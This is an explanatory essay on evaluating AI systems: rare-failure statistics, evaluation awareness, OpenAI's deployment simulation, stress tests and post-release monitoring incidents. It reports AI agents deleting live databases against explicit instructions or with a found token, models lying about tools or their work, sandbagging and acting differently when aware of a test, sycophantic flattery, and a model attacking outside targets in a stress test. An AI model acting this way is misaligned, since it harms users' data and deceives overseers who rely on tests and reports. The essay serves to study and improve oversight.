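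Long tasks give a system more chances to make a mistake. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the system has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of completing the task. To complete it 90% of the time, the system would need to succeed on about 99.9% of steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

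The calculation assumes that every mistake is final, but an agent can often run its code, see an error message and fix the fault. If the chance of an error at each step is *e*, and the agent repairs a share *r* of its errors, the chance of completing *n* steps becomes

(1 − *e*(1 − *r*))^n.

An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps and repairs 90% of its errors completes 100 steps about 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it repairs none. An agent can therefore become much more reliable by getting better at noticing its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

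Some mistakes cannot be repaired, such as a payment to the wrong person or a deleted database with no backup. METR acknowledged that a single mistake could be irreparable in very few of its original tasks. Its time horizons may therefore overstate how well agents would do in work where one wrong action ruins the result.

Errors are not independent either. In conversations, models often keep relying on their own early wrong attempts, so one error makes others more likely. This lowers the chance of recovery, but it also concentrates errors in fewer runs. If 1% of steps go wrong but all the errors occur in 5% of runs, the other 95% of runs have no errors, far more than the 37% that the simple calculation predicts.

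METR's horizons do not fit the simple calculation well. If every task had the same constant risk of failure per minute of human work, the 80% horizon would be 32% of the 50% horizon, or about 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR estimated 25 minutes. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so a model fails some short ones and solves some long ones. Testers should therefore measure success on whole tasks instead of calculating it from success rates on single steps. They can read the transcripts to find the first serious mistake in each run and check whether the agent recovered.

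### Failures too rare to see in a test

Repeated runs are unlikely to reveal very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 independent runs will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,000), yet it will occur about 1,000 times in 10 million uses.

A tester who sees no failures can still calculate how common they might be. If the failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *f*)^n. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

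(1 − *f*)^n = 0.05.

For small *f*, the left side is close to e^(−*nf*), so *nf* is approximately −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

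A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the same claim would need about 47,000 tests. The limit is invalid if testers keep running tests until the result looks good enough, so they should choose the number of tests in advance or use a method designed for repeated checks.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use, but repeated runs of the same prompts may not be independent. If one prompt in 1,000 always causes a failure, a tester who runs 100 prompts ten times each has about a 90% chance of missing such a prompt, while one who runs 1,000 different prompts once each has a 37% chance. Both have run 1,000 tests, but for this kind of failure the first has effectively run only 100. If the scorer overlooks half of all failures, the true limit is twice as high.

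Testing alone becomes impractical for the most serious failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours in American aviation. By the rule of three, showing that rate through testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. Aviation engineers also analyse how individual parts can fail, but AI developers have no equally developed method for language models.

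### Forecasting from small samples

Testers can learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this with the "elicitation probability" of a query, the chance that the model's response shows a particular behaviour. Two queries with probabilities of one in a million and one in a hundred will both usually get a harmless response, but the second is much more worrying. If the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text, a tester can calculate the probability directly from the model's probabilities for each word piece, without waiting for the text to appear. For broader behaviours, the tester can estimate it by sampling many responses to the same query.

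The method then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. As the number of queries grows, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise in a predictable way. If *Q* is the highest probability among *n* queries, the forecast assumes that

−ln(−ln *Q*) = *a* + *b* ln *n*,

where *a* and *b* come from the highest probabilities in the test. In effect, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *Q* by the same factor.

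Suppose the highest probability, *Q*, is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. Then −ln *Q* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. If it falls by the same proportion with each further tenfold increase in queries, the highest probability will be about 0.2% among 10,000 queries and 1.7% among 100,000. A tester who only counted failures would probably have seen none in the first 1,000 queries and had no warning of this rise.

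Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours included giving instructions for dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. This is good evidence that small tests contain useful information about rare failures. However, the forecasts depend on the few highest values in the test, so small errors in those values can change the forecast greatly. If the highest probability among the 1,000 queries in the example were one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%.

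The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same population as those in the test. A new group of users or a new tool can change that population, and an attacker will search for the worst query instead of drawing one at random. A developer with records of past use can at least sample from real conversations, as OpenAI does when it forecasts rates of misbehaviour. Testers cannot measure an elicitation probability or make a forecast for a behaviour that nobody has thought to define.

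## Making tests resemble real use

A developer who wants to know how often a model will misbehave in use has to test it on conversations like those it will have. Most test suites don't consist of such conversations. They cover only failures that somebody anticipated, so they can miss new kinds of misbehaviour. Many of their prompts are unusually hard or artificial because testers chose or wrote them to make models fail. The prompts also often contain cues, such as an exam-style question, that allow a model to detect the test, and it may then behave differently.

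Using hard prompts can by itself raise a measured failure rate by a factor of hundreds. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts benchmark consists of real conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that GPT-5.4 broke OpenAI's rules in 21% of its answers to the benchmark's harassment prompts, but broke those rules in only about 0.063% of replies in ordinary ChatGPT use. The benchmark is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that its error rates do not represent average use.

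### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for several things that can occur separately. A model may be able to tell a test from real use if someone asks it to. It may mention in its reasoning or answer that it thinks it is being tested. It may also change its behaviour because it thinks it is being tested. A model could easily recognise a mathematics exam, for example, without mentioning it or solving the problems any differently.

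There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. According to *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Claude 3 Opus reasoned about being in a test during an information-retrieval task in 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could recognise tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and often understood their exact purpose. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) studied the question systematically and reached the conclusion in its title. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to recognise tests increased with model size, following a power law.

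Models can recognise tests much more often than they mention them. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for an internal signal of testing in six downloadable models. They compared each model's internal state after prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", then used the difference to tell real conversations from the prompts of an honesty test. Measured where it worked best in each model, this signal could pick the test prompt out of a pair more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

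Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The internal signal was also a poor predictor of which answers would contain such a sign, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model. A tester who only searches transcripts for remarks about testing could therefore miss a lot of awareness. However, the internal signal may partly reflect differences in topic and style between real conversations and honesty tests.

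The newest models often remark, on some tests, that they are being tested. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, did so significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports Apollo's results and its conclusion that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short.

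Other testers have reached similar conclusions. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including opportunities for blackmail (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often remarked that it was in a test, and Anthropic did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real situation of that kind. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give any alignment assessment of a frontier model for the same reason.

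The hardest question is whether awareness changes behaviour, because a model may remark that a task looks like a test and then do what it would have done anyway. An experiment can settle this by changing the model's awareness while keeping the task the same. Heidari and colleagues strengthened the internal signal while models wrote, and the models then mentioned tests more often. This shows an effect on what the models wrote about testing, but not on how safely they behaved. Heidari and colleagues also cite Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who altered reasoning models' awareness of a test and found differences in how the models complied with requests.

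Developers more often have a second model read the tested model's reasoning and judge whether awareness of being tested affected the outcome. OpenAI uses "oversight gaming" for cases in which a model acts on thoughts about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the test. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement is an interpretation of the written reasoning and does not establish a cause.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or more carelessly because it believes nothing in the test is real. On a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Testers therefore can't correct for this awareness by assuming that the model is always a little worse in use than in the test.

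### How deployment simulation works

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method that avoids many of these problems by using real conversations as the test. Deployment simulation reruns past conversations with an unreleased model to forecast how it will behave in use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method in outline, and Williams and colleagues give the details. It has five steps:

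1. OpenAI draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI was not yet tracking.
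4. For each behaviour on the list, including any that the audit has added, a language model with fixed instructions labels the replies. The share of replies with that label is the forecast, which OpenAI can use when it decides whether to release the model.
5. After release, OpenAI applies the same labels to real conversations with the new model and compares the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for train times and then asked whether it had checked a live timetable. The new model receives the conversation up to that question, including the old model's first answer, and writes only the next reply. If it falsely claims to have checked, that counts towards the forecast for lying about tools.

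Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all now well behind the frontier. The team tracked 20 behaviours, of which eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of deception or avoiding work, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it has not done.

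OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve models, and it removed identifying information. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use by business customers or through outside developers' software. The results therefore cover only part of how these models are used, and misbehaviour may be more or less common in the rest.

### What the forecasts got right

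Williams and colleagues could compare the simulation with the Challenging Prompts benchmark on nine of the behaviours across three releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). In the other 14 cases, where the change was smaller, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

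The difference between 92% and 54% comes from five cases that only the simulation got right. If the two methods were equally good, a split of five to none would occur about 6% of the time. Three of the five cases concern extremism, where Challenging Prompts could not predict any change because none of the models had failed on its prompts. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 cases right and Challenging Prompts got 7. This is encouraging evidence for the simulation, but the sample is small.

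The forecasts were also usually close to the real rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and even a crude forecast would put them in roughly the right order. In the data Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates, compared with about 0.87 for the old GPT-5.2 rates, which involve no simulation. Correlation is also unaffected by constant bias, so forecasts that were always half the true rate would have a perfect correlation of 1.

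The audit's best result was finding "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran the audit on a simulation of that release and it found the behaviour, so the audit would have given a warning in time. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment they knew of in this period of ChatGPT use. Finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence of how many others the audit would find.

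### Where the forecasts failed

A forecast is useful only if it improves on simpler methods, and the simplest is to assume that each behaviour will be as common as it was with the previous model. Williams and colleagues registered in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would do better than this for GPT-5.4. It did not. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result:

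score = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

where *p* is the forecast rate and *K* is the number of replies with the behaviour among *N* replies. Lower scores are better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (*p*-value 0.66). Some of the individual results, in cases per 100,000 replies, show why:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
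|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools, which nobody could have predicted from the old rate. But its forecast for fabricated facts was much too low, and this error cancelled out that improvement in the overall score. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the real rate was 21 times higher than predicted. In ten million replies, OpenAI would have expected 170 cases and seen about 3,500. A forecast that assumed no change would also have been too low, but much closer.

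The simulation did better where rates changed a lot. It was closer than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. But developers don't know before release which behaviours will change. Picking out the large changes afterwards also guarantees that assuming no change will look bad.

The figures above come from the second of two sets of forecasts. Williams and colleagues registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release they improved the simulation, and they registered the second set on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The pre-release set did not significantly beat either the old rates (*p* = 0.64) or estimates based on Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13).

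The second set initially had a clear advantage over Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006). The advantage shrank (*p* = 0.047) after the team corrected an error that had weakened the Challenging Prompts estimates. Because they made this correction after seeing the outcomes, they do not treat the result as confirmation of their hypothesis. They deserve credit for publishing all the versions, since the final figures alone would not show how much the result depended on these changes.

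To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated environment or chance. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between its software for generating replies and the real product's.

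Later results are mixed. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 when it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations, and several of the errors were larger than chance would explain. It also abandoned checking its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison. A developer that keeps improving its method should keep the old version running until it has checked that version's forecasts.

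Developers can partly cancel the environment's bias by comparing two simulations. If *Y* is the old model and *X* is the new one, the corrected forecast is

real rate of *Y* × (simulated rate of *X* / simulated rate of *Y*),

with both models answering the same conversations with *Y*. For harassment, GPT-5.2 had a simulated rate of 37.6 and a real rate of 56.0, so the simulation was clearly too low. Multiplying 56.0 by 36.5/37.6 gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the uncorrected 36.5. The correction does not always help. It improves the forecast for only four of the nine behaviours with published figures, perhaps because it adds the sampling error of a second simulation.

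### Whether models recognise a replayed conversation

Replayed conversations contain few cues that they are tests. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They had a monitor search the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. They had another monitor look for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. The term is broader than evaluation awareness because, as OpenAI notes in its research on metagaming, models often do not distinguish clearly between a test and a training exercise.

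| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench (software faults) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
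| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |
| MonorepoBench (private programming tasks) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |

The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised 98.9% to 100% of the ordinary tests as tests, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Keeping a test private did not help, because its format still showed that it was a test. When the copy mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

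The measures gave very different results on AIME. The copy identified almost every transcript as a test when asked, but the model hardly ever reasoned about grading while it solved the problems. Averages across the scheming tests can also mislead, because nearly all of the alignment-test remarks came from a single test about sabotaging safety evaluations. The remarks occurred in 44% of runs on that test and in less than 3% on most of the others.

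The similar figures for real and simulated conversations are good evidence that the simulation adds few cues that look like a test. The two may still be distinguishable, because the copy's task was to separate tests from real use, not to tell real replies from replayed ones. A model could detect oddities in replayed conversations without classifying them as tests.

### Replacing the agent's tools

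An agent's next turn may involve hundreds of actions, such as reading files, changing code or sending requests to other services. Testers can't let an unreleased model take such actions on live systems, because it might do the damage the test is supposed to predict. It is also rarely practical to recreate every file and service as it was during the original conversation.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, the simulator writes what the tool would have returned. They tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator and GPT-5.5 as the new agent. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, and a database of real tool responses. It could also read from network services but not change them. If a command needed only the code, the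 simulator could run it on the copy and return the real result.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, one real and one simulated version of the same turn and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. A perfect simulation would score 50%, because the judge could only guess.

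A score near 50% shows only that this judge could not tell simulated sessions from real ones. The judge did somewhat better with newer models. OpenAI reports that a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol chose the simulated version 42% of the time in tests of that model, and reports 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This means the judge correctly identified the real session in about 57% of the Astra comparisons.

A more useful test is whether the forecasts come true. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, than GPT-5.5 had taken. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees began using the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which probably made the forecast easier.

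The results for GPT-6 Astra are harder to interpret. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Part of the gap with the original sessions may reflect differences between models, since those sessions came from a mixture of them. Still, the low awareness that Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2 in chat evidently does not hold for every newer model and setting.

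Spoken awareness does not explain Astra's better result. When OpenAI considered only tasks where neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Unspoken awareness or weaker detection could still have contributed. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's is shorter and reveals misbehaviour less often than Sol's. Some of the fall from 73 to 34 may therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

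### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers do not have OpenAI's records, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. Its creators gathered the chats in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

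Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. When used to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a behaviour, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time. They can help an outsider tell common problems from rare ones, but they are a poor basis for choosing between two similar models.

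Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the model that labelled the replies, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the rise could be due to chance. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's models, so it may work less well for other companies' models, and nobody has shown that it can predict how agents behave.

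For a company that builds a product on someone else's model, its own past conversations may be better test material than WildChat. Suppose the shop from the earlier examples has 20,000 chats that its customers have allowed it to use. Before switching to a new model, it could replay them with that model, using a simulated refund system so that no money moves. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 replies would appear about 20 times, but one that occurs 1.7 times in 100,000 would probably not appear. The shop should also replay the chats with its current model, because comparing those results with its real records would show how far it can trust the simulation.

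### What past conversations cannot show

Past conversations contain only what people asked of an older model. If the new model can control a computer or work for a whole day, users will give it tasks that nobody gave its predecessor. New tools, news events and the school year also change what people ask. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week with one model than from one model to the next, though changes to OpenAI's instructions to the models may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations, which helps with gradual changes but not with a completely new use.

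The method also tests only one reply, or one turn of an agent's work, and all the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. If the new model tends to make a wrong assumption early and keep building on it, as models often do when users reveal information gradually, the simulation will show only the first step. It also can't show how users would react to the new model, such as by trusting it more. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in early experiments, but an improvement would have required realistic simulated users, which are difficult to build.

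A test sample may be too small to include rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Even if a rarer failure appears in the sample, the audit may not detect it.

### Why stress tests remain necessary

Stress tests create situations that are rare in ordinary use, so they can find failures that replayed conversations would almost never contain. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. OpenAI reports that Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as trying to insert harmful code into open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 of 500. In the 54,218 replayed coding tasks, by contrast, OpenAI's monitor found no behaviour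 at its highest level of severity.

AISI designed the situation to tempt Astra, so the 60 cases do not mean that Astra would do this in 12% of real tasks. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much that influenced its actions. But the test still revealed a danger that the developer would not have found by replaying ordinary work. Clearer instructions prevented nearly all of the attacks, so the developer could test them as a remedy.

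Testers can make stress tests harder for the model to recognise by starting from real conversations instead of invented ones, as OpenAI does for many of its own. In every stress test, they should also measure whether the model is aware of being tested, and report the results with and without the runs in which it mentioned this. If the two results differ greatly, awareness may have affected the behaviour. Similar results don't rule out awareness, because the model may be aware without mentioning it.

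Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by replaying a larger share of risky conversations than of others, then correcting for the difference. Suppose a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and only in the riskiest 1% of them, where its rate is therefore one in 100,000. If a tester draws half of a one-million-conversation sample from the risky group, the failure should appear about five times, compared with an average of 0.1 times in a purely random sample. Multiplying the rate in the risky group by 0.01 gives the rate for all conversations. The calculation fails if the tester misjudges which conversations are risky, which can happen when a new tool makes a previously harmless kind of request dangerous.

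## Watching for failures after release

Some failures appear only after release. With millions of users, even a fault too rare to show up in testing will soon affect someone. People also connect a model to tools and accounts that its developer never tried together, and find new uses for it. A test result describes the system as it was configured on the date of the test. The developer keeps changing it afterward, for example by adding a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model is given before each conversation) or by running the model on different servers.

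Methods for monitoring a released system are still immature. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on workshops with practitioners, quotes repeated calls for guidance on monitoring. Much of the best evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own failures, which are detailed but not independent.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

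On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a model update before release. Automated tests of abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. In an A/B test, which gave the update to a small group of users while the rest kept the old version, people seemed to like it. Only the staff who chatted with the model at length had doubts, some of whom said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results from users.

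OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had no release test for it. Such a test would probably have caught the problem. A tester can ask the same questions with and without stating the user's opinion, count how often the answer shifts towards that opinion, and compare the counts for the new and old versions.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to its expert testers. That seems right, but one case does not show how much weight their doubts deserve, because OpenAI did not report how often testers had also doubted updates that turned out well.

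The company also promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release, even when A/B tests look good. In September 2026 it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes went ahead without asking permission.

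### Why approval ratings can hide a fault

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Once a developer trains a model on ratings, high ratings are weaker evidence of quality, because the training favours whatever people rate highly, including flattery.

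Ratings also come too early to reflect many kinds of harm. A person who asks whether to quit a job may enjoy an encouraging answer and discover only months later that it was bad advice.

An average can hide a serious problem even when the people affected complain. Suppose approval starts at 80%, and an update lowers it to 40% in the 2% of conversations that concern a personal crisis but raises it to 82% in the other 98%. Overall approval still rises to about 81%. If the model flatters users, some of the people it harms will approve too, so the problem is even harder to see.

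Complaints are more informative than approval, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, while a thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer. Developers should therefore separate ratings by type of conversation and have experts check whether some of the most popular answers are accurate and give good advice.

### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

A model can get worse in use even when nobody has changed it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that ran its Claude models:

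- From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer conversations. A routine change on 29 August increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally made very unlikely word pieces probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer.
- Another change in late August exposed a fault in the software that selects the next word piece, which sometimes dropped the most probable one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

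Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and had tried changes on small groups first. It says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Averaging would also have made the first fault very hard to detect. Suppose the model normally succeeds on 80% of tasks but on only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average falls by 0.16 percentage points. A tester would need almost a million attempts before the change and as many after it to detect that fall reliably. If the tester instead sends the same tasks to each type of server and compares the results, about 80 attempts on each are enough.

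Users noticed the fault because it was concentrated in certain conversations. After one request went to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one misdirected message. Anthropic has since said it will run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The quality of Claude Code declined again in March and April 2026, this time because of changes to the product around the model. The table is based on Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

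| Change | In use | Evidence before release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Tests showed slightly worse results and much shorter delays | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an hour without activity | 26 March to 10 April | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | A bug repeated the deletion at every turn, making the agent forgetful |
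| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 to 20 April | Several weeks of testing showed no decline | A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic's tests had shown a small loss from the first of the three problems, but Anthropic misjudged whether users would accept it. InfoQ (2026) is therefore not quite right that the tests and staff use failed to catch any of the three. Watching which setting people chose would not have corrected the mistake, because most users kept the new default even after the choice was made clearer in the product.

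A tester could find the second problem only by leaving a session idle for more than an hour and then continuing it for several turns. Ordinary use by staff should have included such sessions, but an unrelated change hid the bug in most of them. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic could have found the third problem before release by running the broader tests that already existed.

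These problems did not affect Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to access the models, so anyone who tested Claude through the API would not have seen them.

Customers can sometimes find such changes in their own records. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of her claims. Her measure is useful because a program can calculate it without judging whether the code is good.

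### Agents that deleted live databases

When an agent can change live data, a single bad action may do lasting damage. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had told it not to make any changes, eleven times in capital letters.

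The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he restored it himself, as Fortune (2025) reported. When he questioned the agent, it said that it had panicked after a query returned nothing. That is weak evidence about the cause, because models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately. The false statement about recovery may have a simpler explanation, since Replit's chief executive said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", according to TechTarget.

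Rabanser and colleagues list this failure among cases where agents had seemed capable in internal assessments. In a more relevant test, developers would give the agent a copy of the application, forbid changes, make a query return nothing, and count how often the agent changes something anyway. But by the rule of three, even after 300 runs without a violation, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which is far too high for an action that can destroy a business's data.

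Removing the agent's access is safer. Replit had used the same database for development and live data, and responded by separating them. Replit now states in its documentation that its agent cannot modify the live database. However, when a user publishes an application, structural changes from the development database, including deleted tables, also apply to the live one. An agent's mistake could therefore still reach live data if the user publishes without noticing it.

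A similar failure in April 2026 involved products from several companies. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using an agent made by Cursor that ran Claude Opus 4.6. According to a press report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. It found an access token in an unrelated file and, without asking for help, used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

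Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. The token also gave access to the customer's whole account, although Railway offered tokens with narrower access. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

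Railway's chief executive responded to the deletion by saying, "We have evals for this." But Railway could not test every agent its customers might use, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic controlled what PocketOS's token allowed. PocketOS was in the best position to test how these parts worked together. A company in that position can list every password and token its agent could find, use a copy of the system to try the most destructive command each one allows, and practise restoring the data.

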